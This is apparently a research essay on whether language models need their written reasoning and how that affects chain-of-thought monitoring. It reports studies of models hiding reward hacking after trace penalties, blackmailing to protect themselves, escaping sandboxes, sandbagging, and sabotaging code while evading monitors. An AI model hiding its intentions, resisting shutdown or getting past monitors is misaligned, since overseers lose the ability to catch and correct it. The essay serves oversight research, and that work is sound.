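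Before Astra, added layers cannot have been the main reason models could do more without writing anything down. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, point out that leading models have about 100 layers, as GPT-3 had six years ago, while companies have increased test-time reasoning 10,000-fold. Models must have learned to get more out of the same depth, and they may learn to get still more, since many layers in a typical transformer change its prediction very little. Vegesna and Dahal estimate how many layers contribute substantially by converting the network's internal state into a prediction after each layer and finding where that prediction comes close to the final one.

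They want companies to build far deeper networks. Their own small language models kept improving up to 128 layers, and they project that greater depth would make training about three times as efficient at the largest scales. That projection starts from training runs a million times smaller, so it is a weak guide to what a large company would gain. Still, it gives companies a commercial reason to build deeper networks, which would raise no-CoT ability in addition to any gains from better text prediction.

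Progress with written reasoning seems to depend less on perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov studied 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its perplexity and release date. At a given perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace (35% to 75%, allowing for error) did not depend on lower perplexity.

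The index measures what models can do when they are free to reason, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed models. If it does, training after pretraining is a large source of growth in what models can do with a trace, which would help keep the full limit ahead of the no-trace limit. Astra is also a reason for caution, since its no-trace limit seems to have jumped for reasons that perplexity does not capture.

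### From quick answers to hidden plans

The tests behind the 20-minute horizon put everything the model needs into the prompt, state the question exactly and require only one token in reply, so the result should not be read as 20 minutes of private thought. To deceive its developers, a model would have to notice the opportunity, choose an approach on its own and adjust it as events unfolded. None of the benchmarks measures all of that together, and the time a person needs for a task the model can do is a poor guide to how it will perform on tasks that use other skills. The same model that manages half-hour mathematics problems fails KenKen puzzles that take a person less than a minute.

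Results on the nearest tasks in the suite are mixed. Astra correctly answered 92% of questions about strategic scheming that had a numerical answer, compared with 68% for GPT-5.5. With false alarms held to 1.5%, Astra also recognised 73% of cases where an AI had deliberately underperformed, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5. But Astra was no better than GPT-5.5 at spotting sabotage from an agent's actions alone. These are mostly questions about scheming, and a model that answers them correctly may still be unable to carry out a scheme.

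Commenters on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that four minutes is plenty of time for a person to wonder whether to escape and which harmless-looking steps would help, and that a model on a long task can repeat such thinking any number of times. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes would not be enough to plan an escape or evade good monitors if companies were reasonably competent, but found the trend extremely worrying.

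The limit on depth weakens the repetition argument, because ten hidden thoughts of four minutes each add up to a forty-minute plan only if a written token carries the conclusion of each thought to the next. That token can be something other than honest reasoning, such as a file the agent creates or an odd variable name it chooses. The agent can then build on it, and a reader may see nothing wrong with it.

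Reliability also limits long plans. If a model gets each step right half the time, a ten-step scheme works about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it works about one time in nine, but Astra is that reliable only on steps of a minute or two. A model that can check its progress and try again would succeed more often than these figures, but its failed steps would also give an overseer more to notice.

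Short plans may be enough for some kinds of harm. AISI ran simulated tests of whether models could escape a restricted computing environment, using a monitor that read their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs in the weakest environment. When it did try, it escaped unnoticed 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated operations. The models were free to write out their reasoning, so the test doesn't directly measure what they can do without chain of thought. But if monitors mostly miss simple actions, those are also the actions a model is most likely to manage within a few minutes' worth of unwritten thought.

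## Whether longer reasoning makes the text more or less necessary

Tests of immediate answers give a model no room to write, but in practice developers mostly let models write more. The extra tokens may contain steps that the model could not do without writing them out, or they may only repeat and check an answer it has already reached. Either kind of text can help an overseer, so evidence that longer traces are easier to monitor does not show that models need them more.

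### Longer traces are easier to monitor

The broadest evidence on length comes from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al.), which introduced most of the tests that OpenAI later used on Astra. According to OpenAI's summary, the study includes 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In intervention evaluations, the monitor has to detect the influence of a change to the task; in process evaluations, the steps of a solution; and in outcome-property evaluations, a feature of the result.

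The score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases caught multiplied by the share of innocent cases cleared. If longer traces let a monitor catch 80% of real cases instead of 60%, and it still clears 95% of innocent ones, the score rises from 0.57 to 0.76.

Models that reasoned for longer tended to score higher on monitorability. The clearest weakness was on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where monitorability was very low. That fits the argument from necessity, since agreeing with a user takes little computation.

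Another of the study's experiments suggests that longer reasoning is easier to monitor only partly because the model needs it to reach its answer. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had meaningfully used a hint, and gave the monitor the reasoning it wrote before replying. Monitorability improved, especially when the original reasoning had been short, and improved further when they repeated the question. The replies themselves helped less than this reasoning. None of this later text could have influenced the original answer, yet it helped the monitor judge how the model had reached that answer. Some of the extra text in longer traces may also help the monitor without having influenced the answer.

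### Paying for a smaller model to think longer

A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning in its activations. To measure the effect, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about a hundred. It gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared their monitorability at equal levels of ability.

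A smaller model working at high effort could roughly match a larger one working at low effort and was easier to monitor, but it required more computation. For example, suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 1,000 tokens, and one with 20 billion needs 8,000 to do as well. Computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the smaller model uses 1.6 times as much. It also produces eight times as much text for a monitor to read.

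A developer could also use the extra computation to let the larger model think longer. That would give slightly better results than switching to the smaller model, but less monitorability. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra computation and the small loss of ability that come with choosing the smaller model.

The size of this tax is uncertain. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the pattern. The ability tests resembled the training tasks, and the comparison did not include how long users would have to wait. The trade also requires a smaller model that can do the task, and for the hardest work of the largest models there may be none, however long it reasons.

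Developers can also spend test-time compute on the monitor. OpenAI found that monitors generally did better when they reasoned for longer, and that the extra reasoning helped more when they could read the trace than when they saw only actions and answers.

### Longer limits and harder problems in training

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that length had the opposite effect. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and tested them mostly by adding hints to questions. The paper's title refers to earlier reports that monitorability often improves early in reinforcement learning without being rewarded.

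In one experiment they trained the smaller model on mathematics and varied only the maximum response length during training. In another they varied the difficulty of the training problems. Easy problems were those the model solved in at least half of 16 attempts, hard problems were those it solved less often, and the medium set mixed the two. The table gives the g-mean² scores on four kinds of test.

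| Training condition | Mathematics | Code | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Limit of 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Limit of 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Easy problems | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Medium problems | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Hard problems | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

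The longer reasoning limits made the model slightly better at its tasks but harder to monitor. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a generous limit encourages rambling and repetition, while a tight one encourages concise, informative reasoning.

This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI varied how much already-trained models wrote, whereas Xiong and colleagues varied the training itself. Suppose a model trained with a short limit scores 0.3 for monitorability at low effort and 0.4 at high effort, while one trained with a long limit scores 0.2 and 0.3. More thinking makes both models easier to monitor, but the model trained with the long limit is harder to monitor at either effort level. The training effect may also be specific to small models or to the data Xiong and colleagues used. OpenAI saw no material decline in monitorability over two of its large training runs.

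The result for hard problems may be due more to failed training than to the difficulty of the reasoning. The model seldom solved them, so it seldom earned a reward, and its performance was much worse. But at test time, both models were also less monitorable on larger logic puzzles than on smaller ones, and on graduate-level science than on easier science questions. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a model facing a problem beyond its ability relies on the hint without describing how. However, the harder questions did not make the hint harder to use, which was also true of Anthropic's similar finding in 2025.

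The training data also mattered. With training on mathematics alone, monitorability rose by 0.11 in the first 300 steps and then fell by 0.04. Training on following explicit instructions helped more. When Xiong and colleagues added it as a final stage, the peak score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller model.

These gains did not seem to come from greater reliance on the trace. Judging by attention weights, which set how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, answers from the more monitorable versions of the models tended to draw more on the prompt and less on the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability, because a trace may discuss the prompt openly while doing little to produce the answer. They also changed the conclusion at the end of a trace to see whether the answer would change to match. By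 this measure, reliance on the trace mostly rose with monitorability for Qwen3-4B, but the link was inconsistent outside mathematics for the smaller model.

### Which sentences change the answer

A more direct way to study whether a model needs its reasoning text is to see what happens when it writes something else. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues did this in *Thought Anchors* (2025) with a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

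Like Du and colleagues, the researchers compared the answers the model reached when it continued from before each sentence with those it reached when it continued from after it. They ran 100 continuations of each kind, but used those from before the sentence only if the model replaced it with one that had a different meaning.

Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and backtracked, changed the answer more than calculations did. The older method of interrupting the model and forcing an answer gives calculations the most weight, because the model can reach the answer only after doing them. But once the model has chosen a plan, the calculations follow almost automatically, and if one is missing, the model will probably write it again.

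One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits at four binary digits each make 20. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the leading digit needs only three, and the correct answer is 19. Almost any attempt would include the multiplication 5 × 4, but whether the answer is right depends on a sentence that corrects for the missing digit.

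A model may restate an idea that an experimenter has removed, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. They studied four reasoning models in a scenario where the models sometimes blackmail a person, apparently to protect themselves. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Removing sentences that formed the plan had a larger effect. A reader looking for the model's motive might therefore have picked the sentences that influenced the decision least.

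Edits written by people also tend to understate how much a model uses its reasoning text. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, the model's behaviour changed little. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at the same point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail.

This matters for interpreting the high estimates of padding in Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* They make small changes to the numbers in a step and measure how much the probability of the model's original answer changes, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too:

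score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

If altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 in the first case and from 0.40 to 0.10 in the second, the score is ½ × (0.02 + 0.30), or 0.16. The step is nearly redundant when the earlier steps are right, but it can correct the answer when one of them is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On a standard set of mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large model, were decorative, compared with nearly 60% for the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps from one large model's traces preserved most of its accuracy, which shows that much of the text was unnecessary. But changing numbers is a poor way to test sentences that matter because they choose an approach, so the score may wrongly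 label some of them decorative.

An influence that a trace never mentions can also build up as the trace gets longer. Macar and colleagues took 40 exam questions on which a hint had pushed a model towards a wrong answer, and for each chose a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied more and more of the trace into a prompt that had no hint. The model became gradually more likely to give the hinted answer as the copied portion grew, usually without a jump at any one sentence, so the text itself carried the hint's influence. Hinted traces also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, a sign that the model was questioning itself less.

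### How early the answer settles

Scalena and colleagues found that an answer often settles well before the trace ends. They studied only questions that the models got wrong without a trace. They interrupted the reasoning after every sentence, asked for an answer, and looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence the most. A Gemma 4 model reached that point after 13% to 23% of its tokens on average, depending on the test, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The timing depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task.

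The researchers then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. With 20% of the numbers changed, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs if the changes came before the settling point and in 95% if they came after it. With half changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. Changing half the numbers in the later text therefore still changed more than a quarter of the answers, which is too many to support Scalena and colleagues' conclusion that this text has little or no effect. The later text evidently still affected the model's answers, although the model could have answered without it.

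Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty mattered more. They compared how quickly a probe of the activations and a reader of the trace improved at predicting the final answer. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two rates was 0.417 on exam questions and 0.012 on graduate-level science. Even on the science questions, stopping once the probe was 80% confident cut the tokens by half and kept 97% of the accuracy.

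At least some of the hesitation in the text reflected real uncertainty. On the exam questions, probe confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout 215 of 522 traces. In those traces, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a sudden realisation 0.020 times per step, compared with 0.045 in the others.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the same delay in nine open models on seven sets of problems. At each step they checked whether the activations favoured the correct answer and whether the model had written it yet. The two checks matched on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the internal signal had already stopped changing while the model went on writing, and replacing the text at such steps barely changed accuracy.

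Agreement also tended to be lower where traces improved accuracy most. A trace can improve accuracy even if parts of it contribute nothing. For example, a model may need 500 tokens to find an answer and then write another 2,000 before stating it. The measure also uses a low threshold for favouring an answer, a probability above 0.3, which a model undecided between two options would pass.

Older kinds of model seem to settle on an answer later in the chain. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested three small models that had not been trained in long reasoning. Individual steps had the most influence 70% to 85% of the way through, but the chains were short, which left little room for a long run of less influential steps after that point.

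Additional length is more clearly useful when a model has not finished the work. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) gave versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, addition problems with up to six digits. As the token limit rose towards 2,048, the version that had completed reinforcement learning kept solving more problems, particularly longer sums, while the earlier versions levelled off sooner. The earlier versions also answered better when Dalton gave them this version's traces, so at least part of the benefit came from what it wrote. But on six-digit sums, the version that had completed reinforcement learning often got stuck and never finished, sometimes even with a very large limit.

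### Many attempts instead of a long one

Developers can also divide a compute budget among many shorter traces. Since this does not lengthen any one chain of dependent steps, it helps mainly with problems the model can already solve, but unreliably. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, though the developer still needs a way to recognise a successful attempt. Real attempts are not fully independent. In Scalena and colleagues' tests of gpt-oss-20b on mathematics, the sets of provisional answers in two traces for the same question had a median overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets, so some of the extra computation repeats the same work.

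Sampling many attempts doesn't change how much the model needs to write in each one, but it can make any single trace look unnecessary. If a system takes the most common answer from 25 traces, altering one will seldom change the result, even though removing all 25 might leave the system unable to solve the problem. To test whether the system needs written reasoning, an experimenter has to intervene on all the traces together.

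Sampling more traces gives a monitor more chances to see a hidden influence, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. If each trace independently mentions the influence 10% of the time, 20 traces have an 88% chance of containing at least one mention. But if the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest traces, it will also flag at least one trace in 64% of sets of 20 honest traces. Voting across traces doesn't remove a bias that pushes every trace the same way, as the patient's sex did in the thyroid experiment.

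### Notes, files and tool calls

An agent, a model that works through a task by taking repeated actions, also adds length when it needs outside information. It cannot work out through silent computation what a private database contains or whether a colleague has replied, so it has to write a request and read the result. On a long job it may also fill its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and can then continue only from what it has saved in notes and files.

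Suppose an agent repairing a program runs 300 tests, finds three failures, fixes one and records the other two in a file. If it resumes without access to its earlier text, it depends entirely on the file. Changing the name of one failing test in the file would send it to the wrong part of the program, but deleting a remark such as "now I'll look at the parser" would probably make no difference.

Long agent work therefore makes some text indispensable, but that text may not explain the agent's choices. The file may list two remaining failures but omit why the agent fixed the other one first, or that it did so by weakening the test. OpenAI found that monitors do far worse with only actions and outputs, which suggests that such records are a poor substitute for the reasoning behind them. How much of that reasoning agents need is less clear. Scalena and colleagues did not test agents, and they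 point out that a long task may have no single answer and therefore no clear point at which the answer settles.

Longer reasoning contains more necessary text when later steps depend on what the model adds, such as an intermediate result, a change of plan or the output of a tool. Once the model has settled on an answer, most of the additional text is padding, even if it looks like careful checking. A developer can estimate where padding begins by raising the token limit and measuring accuracy. If a model solves 40% of a set of problems with 1,000 tokens, 70% with 4,000 and 71% with 16,000, it needed almost none of the last 12,000 tokens for those problems. On a harder set, it might need those 12,000 tokens to succeed.

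## Whether training on outcomes moves reasoning out of readable text

Models learned to write long reasoning traces through outcome-based reinforcement learning. The same training might teach them to write in ways people can't follow, or to leave out what an overseer wants to see. How likely either is depends on how the reward changes the words a model writes.

### How the reward reaches the words

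In a common version of this training, the model attempts each problem several times, writing a trace and then an answer each time. A program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the average:

advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward over all attempts at the problem

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.25. The algorithm then makes the network more likely to produce the tokens in the correct attempts and less likely to produce those in the incorrect ones, in proportion to the size of each attempt's advantage.

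This procedure does not depend on what the tokens mean. Suppose one correct attempt contains "the train covers 120 km in 2 hours, so its speed is 60 km/h" and the other contains "120/2 60 ok". Both have an advantage of 0.75. If the second attempt also contained a joke, the joke would become more likely too, although it did not help produce the answer. Over thousands of problems, useless tokens appear about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, so the adjustments to them mostly cancel. The remaining adjustments favour any text that raises the chance of a correct answer, whether or not a person can read it.

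### Why the text may stay readable anyway

A model writes in human language when training on outcomes begins, and the training favours another style only if that style succeeds more often. As a simplified example, suppose each style's share of traces in the next round equals its share of the successful traces in this one. Readable traces succeed 50% of the time, garbled ones succeed 51% of the time, and 1% of traces are garbled at the start. The odds of a garbled trace then grow by a factor of 1.02 each round, and half of all traces are garbled after about 232 rounds. If both styles succeed equally often, the share of garbled traces changes only by chance. If the model never writes a garbled trace, training cannot reinforce that style.

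Researchers have begun to measure such pressures in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for identifying which training pressures make a given model trait more common. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, developed the framework mainly to find what causes misaligned traits, but readability is also a trait that training can make more or less common.

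A private code is harder to learn than the example suggests, because the network has to learn both to write it and to use it. Until it can do both, the code makes answers worse. Dropping words the network doesn't need doesn't make answers worse, so drift is more likely to produce shorthand than an invented language.

Some developers also train the wording of the reasoning directly, before reinforcement learning begins. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a survey of how developers of open models train them, describes a "cold start" in which a model first learns to imitate long written solutions. If those solutions are readable, the model already writes readable reasoning when reinforcement learning starts. The survey also notes that some developers train agents separately from models that answer mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Agents' traces may therefore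 have quite different properties from the traces in most studies, which come from models answering questions.

### Odd words and mixed languages

DeepSeek reported some drift away from readable text in January 2025. It trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning, and the model's traces mixed languages and were hard to read. For its main model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the trace in one language, which slightly lowered performance. Mixing languages therefore seems to have improved performance slightly, as drift must do to persist. But a monitor that handles both languages can still read such a trace.

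Later that year, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that o3, an OpenAI model, used words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in its reasoning traces in ways that were hard to interpret. Training may have reinforced these words just because they happened to appear in successful attempts, so their odd use does not show that they carry hidden reasoning.

Newer OpenAI models write in a clipped style. In samples OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 leaves out articles and subjects, as in "Need follow weird instruction", and GPT-5.6 Sol replaces most of a physics solution with a single line of symbols. A reader who knows the subject can follow both. OpenAI had asked for unusual formatting in these samples, so they are weak evidence of how the models normally write. So far, drift seems to have made traces less pleasant to read but not unreadable.

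### Rewarding shorter traces

A length penalty rewards the model for leaving words out, which can damage its reasoning trace. This happened when Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with such a penalty, and they later repaired the model. They applied the penalty only to correct answers so that the model could not increase its reward by giving up early.

To measure the effect, Anwar and colleagues had another model rate each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The overall score is the square root of the two ratings' product. A perfectly legible trace that leaves out some steps might get 4 for legibility and 3 for coverage, for an overall score of √12, or about 3.46.

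| Test | Before the penalty | After 100 training steps | After 200 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| Competition mathematics | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| Broad exam questions | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The losses were small but still growing at the end. They were larger on science and competition mathematics than on the exam questions, which are easier and may require less reasoning that could be omitted. The compression training also included science questions, which could explain why the science traces lost the most.

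These scores measure clarity, and a shorter trace can be just as necessary as a longer one. Suppose a model scores 90% with a trace and 30% without one on a test with four options, so its load-bearing share is 60 ÷ 65, or 0.92. If a penalty cuts the average trace from 4,000 tokens to 1,000 and neither score changes, the share is still 0.92. The penalty has removed padding, and each remaining token contributes more on average. But if the model has learned to do some steps silently, its score without a trace might rise to 60%, and the share would fall to 30 ÷ 65, or 0.46. Anwar and colleagues did not measure which of these happened. Astra looks more like the second case, since it writes less than Sol and can do more without writing, though better pretraining could explain both.

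A cap on length doesn't reduce the model's reward until the model exceeds it, whereas a length penalty rewards the model for every word it drops, including words that only a monitor needs. Xiong and colleagues found that a small model was easier to monitor after training with a tighter cap.

### Penalties that reach the trace

Baker and colleagues (March 2025), in *CoT Monitoring*, first demonstrated the risk of penalising plans to cheat that appear in a model's trace. While OpenAI was training one of its leading reasoning models, they had GPT-4o, an older model, read the traces for signs of reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task without properly doing it. GPT-4o was very effective, and much better than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. But when the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the agent learned, under strong training pressure, to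 keep cheating while hiding its intention.

The same thing can happen by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training, solution features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning traces. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

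If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while hacks mentioned in the trace fell by only a tenth, from about 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its hacks, but in far fewer words.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reward no longer depended on the traces. The frequency of words about hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the traces to stop mentioning hacking. The comparison does not show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which outcome-based training often encourages anyway.

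The model could drop its remarks about hacking and still hack, so those remarks were not load-bearing. If it had needed to work out the hack in writing, the penalty would have forced it to hack less or to find another way to write the same reasoning. A penalty can quickly remove a model's tendency to write something, which Korbak and colleagues distinguish from a need to write it.

Training can make the trace less informative even when only the answer is graded. Suppose a grader marks down answers in which the model admits to guessing. A trace containing "I'll just guess" often leads to such an answer, so those attempts get below-average rewards, and the algorithm makes the words in their traces less likely too. The model learns to stop writing in its trace that it is guessing. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found this kind of effect in experiments.

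Some rewards on the trace are less harmful than others. In *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, researchers classify pairs of rewards, one for the output and one for the trace, by whether they conflict. If the text that scores well also helps the model produce a good output, the two rewards strengthen useful, transparent reasoning. The rewards conflict if the trace reward punishes writing about something the model has to think about to earn the output reward. The researchers trained models to put hidden backdoors into code and to track the result of a series of coin flips, and the classification predicted how monitorability would change. Google's accident looks like a conflict, since shortcuts could earn the task reward but writing about them reduced that reward.

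The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic affected released models. OpenAI had graded traces in some of the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models, though not for GPT-5.5, and it could not rule out subtle effects on monitorability. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let its reward system see the traces in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Neither disclosure shows damage like that in Google's run. The damage probably depends on what the grader checked. A model has little reason to hide anything from a grader that checks the format of an answer, but it has reason to hide cheating from one that penalises it.

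### Writing to order

Even without such accidents, a model might change its trace because it detects that someone is reading it. To do so, it must be able to control what it writes there, an ability researchers call CoT controllability. A model that can freely vary its trace and still solve the problem depends less on what it writes, so controllability is relevant to whether the trace is load-bearing.

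OpenAI introduced a test of this ability, CoT-Control, in March 2026. It has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain relevant words or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

The 13 reasoning models in that study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They usually interpreted the instruction correctly, and many models' traces included statements that they were failing to follow it, but the failures continued. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score slightly. OpenAI also used an automated search to find prompts that improved control, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction, such as leaving out the spaces between words.

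Larger open models had somewhat more control over how they wrote their reasoning than smaller ones, though the gain levelled off as models grew. Longer thinking and reinforcement learning both reduced control. Training a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on mathematics cut its control score by more than a factor of ten. Outcome-based training thus appeared to protect reasoning traces by making models concentrate on the problem and ignore instructions about how to write.

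A high score can mean different things, because some instructions change only the form of the trace. In one of OpenAI's published samples, Astra has to alternate between capital and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem about decaying particles. It does so without a mistake, and its trace still contains every step of the calculation, up to the correct value of about 54. That trace may be just as load-bearing as an ordinary one, and a monitor could still read it.

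Another instruction is to think about anything except the question. When the question is which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse", Astra writes about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug in its trace, then answers correctly. The meaning of that text cannot have contributed to the answer, but the question mainly tests recall, so the model probably didn't need a trace. Control over a trace's content is evidence against dependence on the trace only if the model stays accurate on a problem it could not solve without writing.

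### The reversal in Astra

Astra has far more control over its reasoning traces than its predecessors. Longer traces are harder to control, so OpenAI compared traces of similar length. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. The increase was consistent across three sets of questions and eight kinds of instruction.

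Astra improved on Sol by many more percentage points than Sol improved on GPT-5.5. But the odds, meaning the number of traces that follow the instruction for each one that doesn't, rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 to Sol (0.017 to 0.19) and about eightfold from Sol to Astra (0.19 to 1.56). Measured in odds, control was growing at least as fast before Astra, which weakens the case that something peculiar to Astra caused the whole rise.

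Cheng reported in October that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, still had more control over its traces than any current model, and that Gemini models generally had more than OpenAI's. Nobody had noticed this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, because CoT-Control did not exist yet. A commenter replied that the model is unusual in other ways too. Still, if an older model had such strong control, control can grow without a jump in no-CoT ability like Astra's, even though the two rose together in OpenAI's models.

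The effect of reinforcement learning changed with Astra, where it increased control instead of reducing it. Pachocki and his co-workers later found that both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control.

The contrast with the Olmo result may come from what the models were trained on. Training only on mathematics doesn't reward following instructions about style, so a model may get worse at it. The leading companies train on a much wider range of tasks, many of which reward following detailed instructions. That skill could extend to the reasoning trace. Training on text written by other models could have a similar effect if the text includes examples of reasoning in a prescribed style. These explanations fit the results, but testing them would require training the same model on different mixtures of tasks and measuring its control over the trace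 throughout training.

### Cause or exposure

Outcome-based training might teach the network to do steps without writing them down, or it might only expose an ability the model already had. After pretraining, a model might be able to solve a problem in one pass but still write out the steps, because people do so in the text it learned from. Reinforcement learning would then give attempts with little writing as much reward as attempts that spell out the steps.

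For inherently serial tasks, outcome-based training can instead make a model depend on its text, as it did with He and colleagues' small transformers. Such training also hasn't stopped large models from writing about awkward subjects. During Astra's training, remarks in the trace about how the model would be graded or monitored became slightly more common, as they had during Sol's.

Evidence for exposure comes from the correlation draganover found between text prediction and no-CoT ability. But the models tested for no-CoT ability had already had further training, and companies with better base models may also use more reinforcement learning. The correlation therefore cannot rule out that reinforcement learning contributed. draganover wants all the leading companies to publish how perplexity relates to no-CoT time horizons in their models, as OpenAI has done.

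A company could tell the two explanations apart by saving versions of one model during reinforcement learning and testing each with and without a trace. Training would have changed only what the model tends to write if accuracy without a trace stayed flat while the traces became shorter or vaguer, but would have moved some reasoning out of the text if that accuracy rose. The test would have to allow for versions that do badly at first only because they are not used to answering immediately.

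So far, the findings of Pachocki and his co-workers suggest that a model's ability to solve problems without a chain of thought comes from pretraining and architecture, and its control over the trace from later training. If this holds at other companies, outcome-based training is not the main reason models need their traces less. It matters more for what happens to text they no longer need. While a model needs to write out a step, dropping that step lowers its reward, so outcome-based training preserves it. Once the model can do without the step, its reward no longer depends on writing it, and a small length penalty or a grader that accidentally sees the trace can remove it.

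One of OpenAI's sabotage tests fits this account. OpenAI asked models to do real programming work while secretly carrying out a harmful task, such as disabling monitoring or transferring a model's protected weights. The models either received step-by-step instructions for the sabotage or had to work out the steps themselves. Astra was much better than Sol at evading a monitor that read only the trace, particularly when it had the instructions and used little reasoning effort. In those cases it had less to work out, so it needed to write less down. Astra almost never evaded a sensitive monitor, built for the test, that also had access to its actions.

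## Whether tokens work through what they say: filler tokens, meaningless traces and encoded reasoning

A model can need the tokens in its trace without needing what they mean to a human reader. Extra tokens may help only because they let the network do more computation. Training may have taught the model to produce text in a certain format before it answers, whatever the content. Or the tokens may encode the working in a form that people can't read. In each case the removal test would show that the trace is load-bearing, but a reader would learn little from it about how the model reached its answer.

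### More room but no longer chain

Filler tokens, usually a row of dots, have no content about the problem. The network still runs each dot through all its layers, and at each one it can attend to the question and work on a different part of it. But the next token is a dot whatever the network has computed, so no result from the top layer can return to the bottom. With 100 dots, a 100-layer model does far more computation than when it answers immediately, but its longest chain of dependent steps is still about 100 layers.

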